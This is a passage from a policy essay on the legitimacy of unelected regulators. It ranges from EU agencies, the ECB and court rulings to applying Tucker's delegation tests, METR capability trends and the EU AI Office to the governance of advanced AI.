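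Majone would also let politicians overrule a regulator, as long as doing so is neither too easy nor too hard. His model is Germany's merger rules. A company whose merger the cartel office has blocked can appeal to the economics minister, who can overrule the office, but only publicly and after obtaining the opinion of another independent body. By this standard the ECB was badly designed, because politicians can override it only through a treaty change. Majone saw some justification for that, since a new bank had to win a reputation quickly, but he thought its designers could have made it more accountable.

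Still, Majone resists the usual remedy of giving the European Parliament more control. He wrote in 1998 that European voters wanted economic integration but not a European state, and that the lack of parliamentary democracy at EU level was therefore "democratically justified".

The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik also defends the EU's input legitimacy. *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik 2002) starts with the limits on the EU's power. Its budget was capped at about 1.3% of GDP, and its staff was roughly one-fortieth the size of the comparable US federal workforce. An ordinary law needed at least 74% of the governments' weighted votes. Elected ministers cast those votes under instructions from home, and the directly elected Parliament had to agree to much of the legislation.

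He also thinks critics compare the wrong things, because judging the EU by its mix of tasks is a bit like judging a country's democracy by its courts and central bank. The EU specialises in jobs such as central banking, competition cases and technical rules, which most democracies also keep away from elections at home. Taxes, pensions, schools and hospitals, which voters care about most, stay with national governments.

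Moravcsik's argument most relevant to slow-moving risks is that insulated institutions can sometimes represent the majority better than elections do. Small groups with a lot at stake organise and lobby, while a majority with weaker or longer-term interests hardly notices. In trade policy, for example, protected industries often defeat consumers who would each save a little from cheaper imports. People whom a chemical might harm in twenty years are in much the same position.

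### Winners, losers and a missing opposition

Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept a good deal of this. If a policy really makes some people better off and nobody worse off, they agree that experts may handle it better than a parliamentary majority. But they don't think most EU policies are like that, and they place them on a scale:

- Court rulings on property rights and some product safety standards have few correct answers, and experts can apply them once legislators have settled the law.
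- Interest rates and competition policy affect people differently, and governments delegate them mainly to make promises believable.
- Market, environmental and social rules often fix a real problem but leave some people worse off, such as a factory owner who has to pay for cleaner chimneys.
- Spending programmes openly take from some people and give to others.

Insulation is easy to defend at the top of this scale and hard to defend lower down. Most of the risks in the European cases fall into the third group. For example, a ban on PFAS would protect people who drink contaminated water but cost the firms that use the chemicals, and laboratory research cannot determine how to weigh that benefit against that cost.

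Follesdal and Hix also object to judging the EU by whether its policies happen to match what voters want now, because people form their opinions partly by hearing rival parties argue. Moravcsik takes low public interest in EU regulation as a reason not to hold elections about it, but Follesdal and Hix reply that interest may be low because no party has given people a choice. In a national parliament, an opposition offers a different team and programme. The EU had nothing similar, so voters who disliked a particular policy could easily come to oppose the whole EU.

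An unelected ruler may govern well for years, but citizens have no dependable way to make sure the next one will. Follesdal and Hix doubt that regulators are safer from special interests, because the firms they regulate lobby them heavily.

Both sides' descriptions of the EU have since become less accurate. The governments agreed in 2020 to borrow up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic, so the fiscal limits that reassured Moravcsik are looser. The Parliament gained an equal say over most laws in 2009, and since 2014 the main European parties have named candidates for Commission president before the election. But the governments chose none of those candidates in 2019, and few voters could name them.

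Majone disagrees with Follesdal and Hix less than the titles of their papers suggest. He wants elected politicians to settle serious conflicts between values, and they would let a food safety agency work undisturbed once the law is clear. (Tucker's tests for delegation also require legislators to settle the goal.) They differ over how often the law is clear. The biocides law, for example, left the Commission to decide which chemicals counted as endocrine disruptors, and the fight over winners and losers took place over that decision.

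### Courts as a check on delegation

Courts provide some of the oversight that voters can't. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged the bill it received. In 1958 the European Court of Justice annulled the decision and set a limit on delegation that still shapes EU agencies. An institution could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" under its own supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy. Delegating such discretion, the court said, would bring about "an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in Patrin, 2021).

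The court added in *Romano* (1981) that a body without a basis in the treaty could not adopt acts with the force of law. Even so, the EU went from four agencies in 1993 to fifteen in 2003, according to *The Development of Agencies at EU and National Levels* (Geradin and Petit, 2004), and it now has more than thirty.

*Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) describes how agencies acquired influence without formally breaking the Meroni rule. The financial agencies draft technical standards that the Commission adopts and has little room to change. Agencies also issue non-binding guidelines, but a national authority that departs from them may have to explain why, and the agency may name it publicly. This weakens accountability, because a firm can find it harder to challenge a guideline in court than a binding order.

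In 2012, Britain sued over the emergency powers that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had gained over short selling, which means selling shares one doesn't own in the hope of buying them more cheaply later. Britain argued that the agency had too much political discretion. The court's adviser recommended annulling the powers, though mainly because he thought the EU had used the wrong legal basis (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013)).

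The judges upheld it in January 2014. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) explains, ESMA's discretion had narrow limits:

1. There must be a threat to the markets or to financial stability, with effects across borders.
2. National authorities must have failed to act, or to act adequately.
3. ESMA must consider side effects, such as making shares harder to trade, and consult the EU's board for system-wide financial risks.
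4. It must review any measure at least every three months.

The judges were satisfied because courts could review all of this. The ruling lets an agency make binding decisions in a technical field. But its conditions suit a short emergency much better than a danger that builds up over twenty years, because a regulator that may act only once a threat has appeared can't do much to prevent it.

The court tightened its approach again after the collapse of Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group. On 7 June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, transferred the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. Depositors kept their money, but shareholders lost their entire investment and sued. They argued that the agency was really in charge, because the Commission had approved the agency's scheme less than an hour after receiving it.

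In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the technical and discretionary parts of such a scheme were "inextricably linked" and that investors had to challenge the Commission's approval instead of the agency's decision. This keeps responsibility with an institution that Parliament can dismiss. The Commission had followed the agency's preparations, so its approval was less hasty than it sounds, but it is still hard to believe that an hour's work moved the real decision to the Commission's political level. Simoncini notes that the rulings leave two models in place, one in which an agency decides alone under tight conditions and one in which the Commission has to share the decision.

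### The German judges and the ECB

Meroni doesn't constrain the ECB, because the ECB's powers come from the treaty itself, but German complainants challenged its bond purchases in their country's Constitutional Court. The ECB began buying large quantities of government and other public bonds in March 2015 to push inflation up towards 2%, and by November 2019 it held €2,088 billion of them. The complainants included Bernd Lucke, a founder of the right-wing party AfD, and Peter Gauweiler, a former vice-president of Bavaria's conservative CSU (PISM's *German Constitutional Court Undermines ECB Policy and Criticizes CJEU Judgment* (2020)).

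The EU's Court of Justice approved the European Central Bank's bond purchase programme in December 2018. On 5 May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court refused by seven votes to one to follow that ruling (Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020)). This was the first time the German court had declared that the EU court had exceeded its powers, according to EU Law Live's *PSPP*.

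The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains that the EU has only the powers its members have given it, and that they gave the ECB monetary policy but kept most economic policy for themselves. Buying two trillion euros of bonds lowers interest rates, which costs savers money, affects tenants and property owners, and keeps unviable companies in business. The judges thought the ECB had to weigh such effects against its inflation target, and they found no sign that it had. They also criticised the EU court for looking only for "manifest" errors, which they said would let the ECB gradually extend its own powers.

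The judges gave the ECB three months to show that it had weighed the costs. If it didn't, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part. The remedy was therefore for the ECB to give reasons, as Majone would have recommended. The judges didn't find that it had illegally financed governments.

The EU court replied within days that only it could rule on whether an EU institution had broken EU law, and the Commission's president said much the same (European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*). The ECB avoided answering the German court directly and let the Bundesbank pass documents to the German government and parliament. In July 2020 the parliament declared itself satisfied.

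By the following summer the German court had also ruled that the purchases could continue (Brussels Report, *Primacy of EU law is being undermined*, 2021). The Commission still opened legal proceedings against Germany in June 2021 (Euronews, *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling*, 2021). It dropped them on 2 December after Germany promised to respect the primacy of EU law (Agence Europe, *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB 'quantitative easing'*).

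The German ruling took no powers from the ECB, and it let German politicians see reasoning they might not have seen otherwise. But it could have done serious harm. If every national court could decide when the ECB had gone too far, the bank might have to satisfy 21 sets of judges. In October 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal, under heavy government influence, ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. Calling the German ruling a victory for voters is also odd, because the judges who made it serve single twelve-year terms and are better insulated than most regulators.

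### What do citizens accept?

Surveys suggest that people judge these institutions largely by results. In September 2007, 57% of Europeans tended to trust the EU. By the end of 2012, after the financial crisis and the near-collapse of the euro, only 33% did, and distrust had risen from 32% to 57%. Scharpf points out that the EU's institutions had not become obviously less democratic, and concludes that the earlier trust rested on results and that citizens hadn't cared much about the lack of democratic input until things went wrong.

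Trust in the ECB fell in the same surveys, from about half of respondents before the crisis to about a third in 2013. But in late 2012 only 27% of Europeans trusted their national government, six points fewer than trusted the EU. Trust in the EU recovered to 52% by spring 2025. These figures support Moravcsik's observation that insulated institutions are often more popular than elected ones, but this popularity seems to be weakest in a crisis, when an insulated body most needs it.

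In an experiment, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Stockholm University, showed almost 10,000 people in three countries different messages about five international organisations, including the UN and the World Trade Organization. Criticism changed people's opinions more than praise did, and messages from national governments and campaign groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves. A body that governments have insulated so that it can take unpopular decisions is therefore badly placed to defend itself when those governments criticise it.

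With Jan Aart Scholte, they ran an experiment in four countries on what makes people regard such an organisation as legitimate. Fair, open and expert procedures raised confidence, and so did good results. This fits Schmidt and Wood's claim that throughput matters in its own right. However, people reading a short description may care more about procedure than they would during a recession.

There is less evidence about who should govern AI. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three-quarters wanted international laws. These results are encouraging for a supranational regulator, but people can easily support international laws in general. The researchers didn't test whether people would accept an unelected body that blocked a product they used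 or closed a local employer.

### When the experts get it wrong

The euro's first decade illustrates how little voters can do about an insulated body's mistakes. The ECB sets one interest rate for very different economies. Scharpf argues that this rate was too high for Germany, where it deepened the recession of 2001 to 2005, and too low for Spain, Ireland and Greece, where cheap credit fed a boom. The ECB kept average inflation low, so it was fulfilling its mandate. Spanish voters could not have raised the rate through a national election, even if all of them had wanted to.

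In 2011 the ECB raised interest rates twice, in April and July, as the euro crisis was getting worse. Most economists now regard this as a mistake. The bank reversed both increases by December, after Mario Draghi had become president, so insulated officials can correct themselves. But they decide when to do so, and people who lose their jobs in the meantime can't vote them out.

The bank also went beyond setting interest rates. In August 2011 Draghi, then still governor of Italy's central bank, and the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, sent a confidential letter to the Italian government. It called for looser rules on dismissing workers, pension cuts and a balanced budget by 2013. The ECB started buying Italian bonds days later. Trichet and Draghi may have been right about what Italy needed, but voters could hardly hold anyone responsible for the demands. They couldn't remove either man,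 and they didn't see the letter until an Italian newspaper published it in September.

Scharpf argues that citizens used to be able to blame their own government for EU policy. During the euro crisis, governments carried out reforms that they could refuse only by risking their place in the euro, so changing the government no longer changed the policy.

Insulation can also hide lobbying, both in the standards committees, where private companies have influence, and at central banks. In May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, told a closed dinner in London, attended by hedge fund managers, that the bank would speed up its bond purchases before the summer. The ECB published the speech only the next morning, a delay it blamed on an internal error, and the euro promptly fell. The bank then tightened its rules on private meetings and began to publish its board members' diaries,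 which suggests that embarrassment can partly substitute for elections in holding officials to account.

Lobbyists also approach elected politicians, but rival parties have a strong motive to find out and publicize it. When lobbyists approach an insulated body, journalists, auditors and ombudsmen have to expose it instead.

A body that ignores its critics for long enough may lose its powers. When the European Commission kept approving genetically modified crops without majority support, governments eventually took back the right to ban them at home. The United States accused the World Trade Organization's highest judges of inventing obligations that no government had agreed to, and it blocked every new appointment until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear appeals.

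Backlash doesn't prove that a body has abused its power. In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of white-owned farms. The region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and decided two years later that a new one should hear only disputes between governments. The judges had done the job that insulation was meant to protect, but the tribunal's insulation was too weak to prevent its suspension.

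### People who can't vote yet

Defenders of insulation can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that elections often fail to hold politicians accountable for slow-moving risks. Cancers caused by asbestos usually appear 20 to 50 years after someone breathes in the dust. By the time their decisions killed people, most of the ministers who left asbestos on sale in the 1960s had retired or died, so voters couldn't punish them. Majone calls such short-sightedness an intrinsic problem of democratic government.

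If a government saves money today by leaving a danger for 2100, none of the people who will face that danger can vote on the decision, because they haven't been born. An official with a mandate to protect them could at least speak for them, as a trustee does for a child.

But future people can't dismiss the trustee either. They can't say whether they would prefer a cleaner environment or a richer economy, and people alive now write the mandate meant to protect them. Elections and insulation are equally bad on this point, so the argument from future generations removes one objection to insulation but doesn't show that it is better. Showing that would still require evidence that insulated officials look further ahead.

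Voters also have more of a stake in the future than the argument implies. Someone aged 45, roughly the median age in the EU, can expect to live almost 40 more years. A danger that arrives in 2050 therefore threatens most of today's voters personally, and if they neglect it, they do so because they are short-sighted or lack information. Future people's lack of a vote becomes the main problem only for much longer-term dangers.

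The German constitutional judges came close to acting as trustees for the young in 2021, a year after their ruling on the ECB. They held that Germany's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it left so much of the emissions cutting until after 2030 that it threatened the freedom of the young people who had sued. Within months the parliament set a stricter target for 2030 and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The judges relied on the rights of people already alive, and said that future generations as a whole had no individual rights to enforce, though the state still had a duty to protect the environment for them.

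Legislatures have also created officials to speak for future people, with less success. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, which could ask for time to study bills. Members complained about its cost and interference, and let it lapse when its first term ended in 2006. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy's job in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations. The commissioner can't overrule anyone, but the bodies must follow the recommendations or publish their reasons for refusing.

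## Which decisions about advanced AI could be handed to such a body?

For many technical questions, an expert may need no more power than the Welsh commissioner has. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, the former central banker Paul Tucker argues that expertise alone doesn't justify insulation, because a government can ask independent experts to publish their advice and still decide for itself. Like Majone, Tucker thinks the better reason for insulation is to make a government's promises believable. But he adds that every part of government has trouble making believable promises, so that reason alone could lead ministers to delegate almost everything.

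### Tucker's tests

Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, therefore sets further conditions. An agency should get insulated power only if it passes all of these tests:

- Goal: legislators can specify it, and outsiders can monitor whether the agency is meeting it.
- Preferences: the public broadly agrees on the purpose, and the agreement is stable.
- Commitment: politicians would be tempted to abandon the policy once it hurts.
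- Tools: experts expect the agency's instruments to work, and some of those experts work outside the agency.
- Distribution: the agency doesn't have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values.

The full list, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from the book, also requires a legislature that can oversee the agency and a society that rewards its officials with esteem. Keeping prices stable does well on most of these tests, and hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation. In Tucker's view, environmental policy fails the test on preferences because people disagree deeply about how much to spend on the environment.

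*Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* points out that monetary policy now has large effects on who gains and loses, so central banks would lose their independence if governments applied the distribution test strictly. A more workable reading distinguishes decisions that affect who gains and loses from decisions that choose the winners and losers. Raising interest rates hurts people with mortgages, but a central bank does it to control inflation and doesn't single them out. A regulator that decided which industries could use a powerful AI model would be choosing winners and losers directly.

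### Five decisions about AI

Tucker was writing about central banks and financial regulators, so applying the tests to AI takes some judgement.

| Decision | Clear goal? | Settled preferences? | Commitment problem? | Tools work? | Avoids big choices about winners and losers? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | The body |
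| Setting capability thresholds | Yes, once legislators set the acceptable risk | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | The body, within legislators' limits |
| Ordering a model withdrawn | Only with a written trigger | Partly | Severe | Not for downloaded models | No, if many people use it | The body for a few weeks, then politicians |
| Pausing training in general | No | No | Severe | Doubtful | No | Elected governments |
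| Accepting risk or economic disruption | No | No | Some | Unclear | No | Elected legislators |

Testing comes closest to qualifying for delegation. The goal can be simple, such as finding out whether a model can break into a protected network, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Few voters would object to learning the result, though a government proud of its national developer might prefer not to know. The main weakness is that testers still improvise many of their methods, as Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, while drug regulators can rely on an established science of clinical trials. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, so there are few outside experts to check the testers' work.

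A testing body would also need the right to publish. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. Tucker complains of a similar problem in banking, which he calls a "trust us" regime, where supervisors keep their view of each bank secret and nobody can judge the supervisors until a bank fails.

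A capability threshold is a test result above which a developer has extra duties, such as stronger security or a delay before release. Setting one involves a value judgement about how much extra danger the public should accept, and a technical judgement about which test score corresponds to that much danger. Tucker would divide financial stability work similarly, so that politicians approve how resilient the system should be and officials work towards that standard.

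The commitment problem is worst once a model is in use. Thousands of firms may have built it into their products, and a minister would be as reluctant to switch it off as a government is to leave houses on a flood plain without a levee. Developers can foresee this, so they have less reason to hold back a doubtful model. The body could have the power to suspend a model for a few weeks if it crosses a limit that legislators have set. Elected politicians would need to confirm anything longer, because permanent withdrawal could ruin a company, and Tucker thinks that independent agencies should not impose ruinous fines. Suspension would work only for models that run on the developer's own servers, since nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

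A general pause in training does badly on most of the tests. People disagree about what should end it, governments can't easily check what happens in other countries' data centres, and a pause could decide which companies and countries lead the field. The power to halt a single training run because a developer broke its own security conditions is much smaller, and closer to a factory inspector's.

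No expert can say how many lost jobs a faster cure for a disease is worth. Because that question involves both values and money, it stays with legislators under Tucker's tests.

### Months for the models, years for the rules

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that on its largely software tasks this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On tasks with checkable answers, the horizons of public models have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. The table compares this pace with the time that rules have taken.

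| Process | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing the EU's rules on stand-alone high-risk AI | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |
| Writing a typical ISO standard | 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| Passing the AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 10.8 | About 1,800 times |
| Restricting one PFAS chemical in the EU | 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

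The lower rows are arithmetic, not forecasts, and there are reasons to distrust the measure behind them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

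*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Other abilities may be improving more slowly.

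Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only once a year, much more slowly than estimated, it would still grow eightfold in the three years ISO takes to write one standard. Progress could also speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. The EU's postponed rules on high-risk AI don't start to apply until December 2027.

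Advanced AI only partly fits the definition of a slow-moving risk. Prevention still imposes burdens now, and some harms may take years to build up, such as firms' dependence on systems that few people can check or replace. But a new ability to attack computer networks can become dangerous within months of a model's release. This weakens one common argument for insulation, because harm that arrives within eighteen months will often come before the next election, when voters can punish the minister who allowed it. The commitment problem remains, because a minister can be tempted to spare a national developer however soon the harm is due.

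Defenders of delegation conclude the opposite from the same figures. They argue that legislatures, being slower than almost any regulator, should grant standing powers in advance and let someone use them quickly. A central bank can change interest rates in an afternoon. Governments do something like this when they adjust limits under the ozone treaty. Hadfield calls the general difficulty a "pacing" problem, in which governments move slowly compared with industry.

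This is a good argument for standing powers but not necessarily for insulation, because a minister could hold them too. The EU's committees on PFAS were independent and still slow. Whoever holds the powers will also face situations the legislators never imagined. Under Tucker's rule, an independent agency should consult elected politicians before using a legal power in a way nobody contemplated, and only politicians should extend its powers.

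### Can people oversee what they don't understand?

All of these arrangements assume that somebody can judge what the models do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. Rost's main example is a superintelligent AI with a limited public job, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. People couldn't evaluate its reasons, question it effectively or contest its decisions.

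Rost's most original point is that these safeguards would all fail together if overseers could no longer understand a superintelligent system, because every check depends on that understanding. A central bank's checks can work even if one of them is weak. If the bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governor, look at the inflation figures and help choose a successor. Rost thinks the same thing can happen to human regulators of AI if the models outpace the tools for interpreting them.

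Some of today's problem is secrecy. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, although its maker kept the method secret. Disclosure could have fixed that, but it wouldn't help if humans couldn't understand the reasoning itself. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that regulators may face both difficulties. The redactions kept information secret, and METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were also unsure how to interpret much of it.

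However, overseers can often judge a model's results without following its reasoning. An inspector can confirm that a model broke into a test network without knowing how it found the weakness. A failed attempt proves much less, since the model might have succeeded with better instructions. Regulators who don't fully understand a model can therefore establish danger more easily than safety. They could enforce a rule that restricts models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, but they should be wary of certifying any model as safe.

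Rost accepts that the argument may look circular, because it applies democratic theories that value understandable reasons to a system defined as beyond understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same framework, so it isn't designed to fail every institution. That answers only part of the objection, since none of those institutions is beyond human understanding. The argument doesn't favour elected politicians over an insulated body either, since ministers usually understand the models even less. But it undermines the claim that an insulated body can make up for the lack of elections by explaining itself to a parliament, if the parliament can't follow the explanation.

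### Private regulators, national agencies and citizens' assemblies

Hadfield, together with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes paying private companies to do most of the regulating. This "regulatory market" would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do.
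2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete to design tests and requirements that achieve the outcome.
3. Every AI developer has to hire one of them and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks the private regulators and can suspend or cancel their licences.

The nearest existing model for private AI regulators is FINRA, an organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, although a public agency has to approve its rules. Private regulators could pay for technical staff whom governments struggle to hire. They would also let government decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas developers and industry-led standards bodies make much of that decision now.

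Developers, including Clark's own company, would choose and pay their own regulators, which creates an obvious risk of capture. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that misses the government's targets loses its whole market, and that lobbying and job offers influence public regulators too. This reply is persuasive for driverless cars, where officials can count accidents, but much less so for a catastrophe that may happen once in decades, because a lenient regulator could keep a clean record until the disaster. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, gives a cautionary example from finance, describing how international rules before the 2008 crisis let banks use their own risk models, which encouraged them to underestimate the risks.

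National agencies can regulate advanced AI without a treaty. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry for the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they had trained and tested each model and what dangers they knew of. Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, so the government could stop much of the model's use by suspending its registration. Foreign developers would also have to register their models to sell in the country. National agencies can also try different rules and learn from one another, and voters can remove the governments that run them. But closing a country's market to a model doesn't stop criminals abroad from using it to attack that country's hospitals.

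Citizens' assemblies suit the decisions that do worst on Tucker's tests. An assembly is a randomly chosen group of people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens voted in 2017 to recommend allowing abortion, and a referendum the next year approved the change with 66% of the vote. Rost cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that deliberation among people who think differently can outperform individual experts, although it is unclear whether it would outperform a superhuman AI. An assembly could discuss how much economic disruption to accept and hand its conclusions to legislators. It would be a poor way to update a test threshold because it takes months to set up, and whoever chooses its questions and expert witnesses can influence the answers.

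### Distance with control

An insulated body can resist pressure and still answer to elected politicians. Tucker's design rules start with a goal set in law, or several goals in a clear order of priority. The American Interest describes a US housing agency whose director had to extend home ownership, limit losses and protect financial stability. The agency had to make political choices among these aims because Congress hadn't made them. An AI regulator with equal duties to promote innovation and prevent harm would be in the same position.

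Tucker would have a committee of equals decide by vote, publish in advance how it plans to use its discretion, and disclose its disagreements. Politicians could overrule the committee only in public and under a power written into the law, much as Germany's economics minister can overrule the cartel office. Voters could then see whether a politician had a real objection or was helping a friend. Courts would review decisions more strictly if they affected basic rights or rested on a badly drafted mandate. Rost's outline of a limited authority adds regular reauthorisation, which would force legislators to review a body they might otherwise forget.

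Suppose the EU used these devices to create a seven-member AI safety board. Parliament and the Council would both have to approve each appointment, and members would serve long, staggered terms. The two institutions would also write into law the goal that no developer may release a model that gives people without security training more than a 5% chance of breaking into a typical hospital's network. The law would require developers to prove that their models stay below this limit.

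To measure this, the board gives a new model to 400 volunteers, who have a week to break into a replica network. It can't do that for every model, so it also needs a quick screening test, which runs models against 50 simulated networks and compares their scores with the results of four earlier trials. All the figures are invented, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Simulated networks broken into, out of 50 | Volunteers who got in, out of 400 | Plausible true rate |
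|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 (1%) | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| B | 14 | 8 (2%) | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| C | 21 | 14 (3.5%) | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| D | 30 | 36 (9%) | 6.6% to 12.2% |

The threshold depends on whether Model C passes. Its measured rate is below 5%, but its true rate might be above that. Because developers carry the burden of proof, C counts as a failure, and the board requires the full trial for any model that scores above 14. If the board had to prove that a model was dangerous, C would pass and the threshold would be 21. Because the burden of proof changes the threshold even when the evidence is the same, legislators have to assign it themselves.

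Five members vote for 14. The other two want 10, because developers may find ways to get more out of a model after the test, and the board publishes their argument along with its own reasons. The threshold expires after six months, and at the pace METR has measured, time horizons would roughly triple in that period. If the board hasn't set a new threshold by then, every new model needs the full trial until it does. Developers would therefore want the board to vote on time, whereas the Commission's delay in setting criteria for endocrine disruptors suited some of the firms that had lobbied it.

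Suppose a European developer's new model scores 18, and its home government wants it on sale before a rival's. The Council can lift the requirement for up to six months, but only by a qualified majority in a recorded vote, with written reasons. A government that abstains is in effect voting to keep the board's decision, and its abstention is public.

The goal covers only one danger. A model that could attack hospitals by itself might pass the trial because it had refused to help a beginner. Under Tucker's rules for emergencies, the board would report the gap, and elected politicians could give the board temporary powers while they amended the law.

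The developer could also go to court. The judges would ask whether the board had kept to its mandate, used its evidence properly and chosen a restriction no heavier than necessary. The EU's court accepted ESMA's emergency powers partly because judges could review similarly narrow conditions, so it might accept the board's too. Delay is a bigger problem. The EU's General Court ruled on the Commission's overdue endocrine criteria two years after the deadline, and four of the board's thresholds would have expired in that time. Unless the law guaranteed a ruling within weeks, nearly every judgment would concern a threshold that no longer applied.

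## What has the EU's AI Office done with its powers?

No insulated supranational board of this kind exists yet. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the companies that develop these models. By early December it had asked them many questions but had not opened a formal case.

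### How the office is built

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025), about six months before the AI Act entered into force. The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, so in law all its powers are the Commission's. Its staff are civil servants under Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The Act gives the head of the office no fixed term, which would score 0 on that item of Gilardi's index, and it contains no rule against Virkkunen telling officials to drop a case.

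National governments have less influence here than over chemicals and modified crops, because they don't vote on whether to investigate or fine an AI developer. They vote only on the procedural rules for such cases, through comitology. Their main forum is the AI Board, which advises the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Board endorsed rules that let it elect its own chair for two years.

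The Commission selects the independent experts on the scientific panel. If they think a model poses a systemic risk, they can send the office a "qualified alert", which gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model. A separate Advisory Forum has one co-chair from business and one from civil society.

The office is therefore well protected from any single government but hardly protected from the Commission's own leaders. An independent agency would have been harder to build, because deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell may take more discretion than the Meroni doctrine allows an agency. Keeping the powers inside the Commission avoids that problem, and Parliament can dismiss the people responsible as a last resort.

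The drawback is that some of the office's teams promote AI while others police it, and Virkkunen is also responsible for building up Europe's AI industry. The conflict is milder than it was during the BSE crisis, because most of the leading models come from American companies. It would become much more serious if the office had to investigate Mistral, France's best-known developer.

### Which models, and what their developers must do

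*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a definition of a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Anyone who sells such a model must keep technical documentation. According to OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

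The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would reach this threshold in about 12 days at full speed, and longer in practice. Training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so the Commission can add a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

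Developers in this category must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Developers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties after release (CERRE, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, 2025). Developers must also notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (ITM, 2025).

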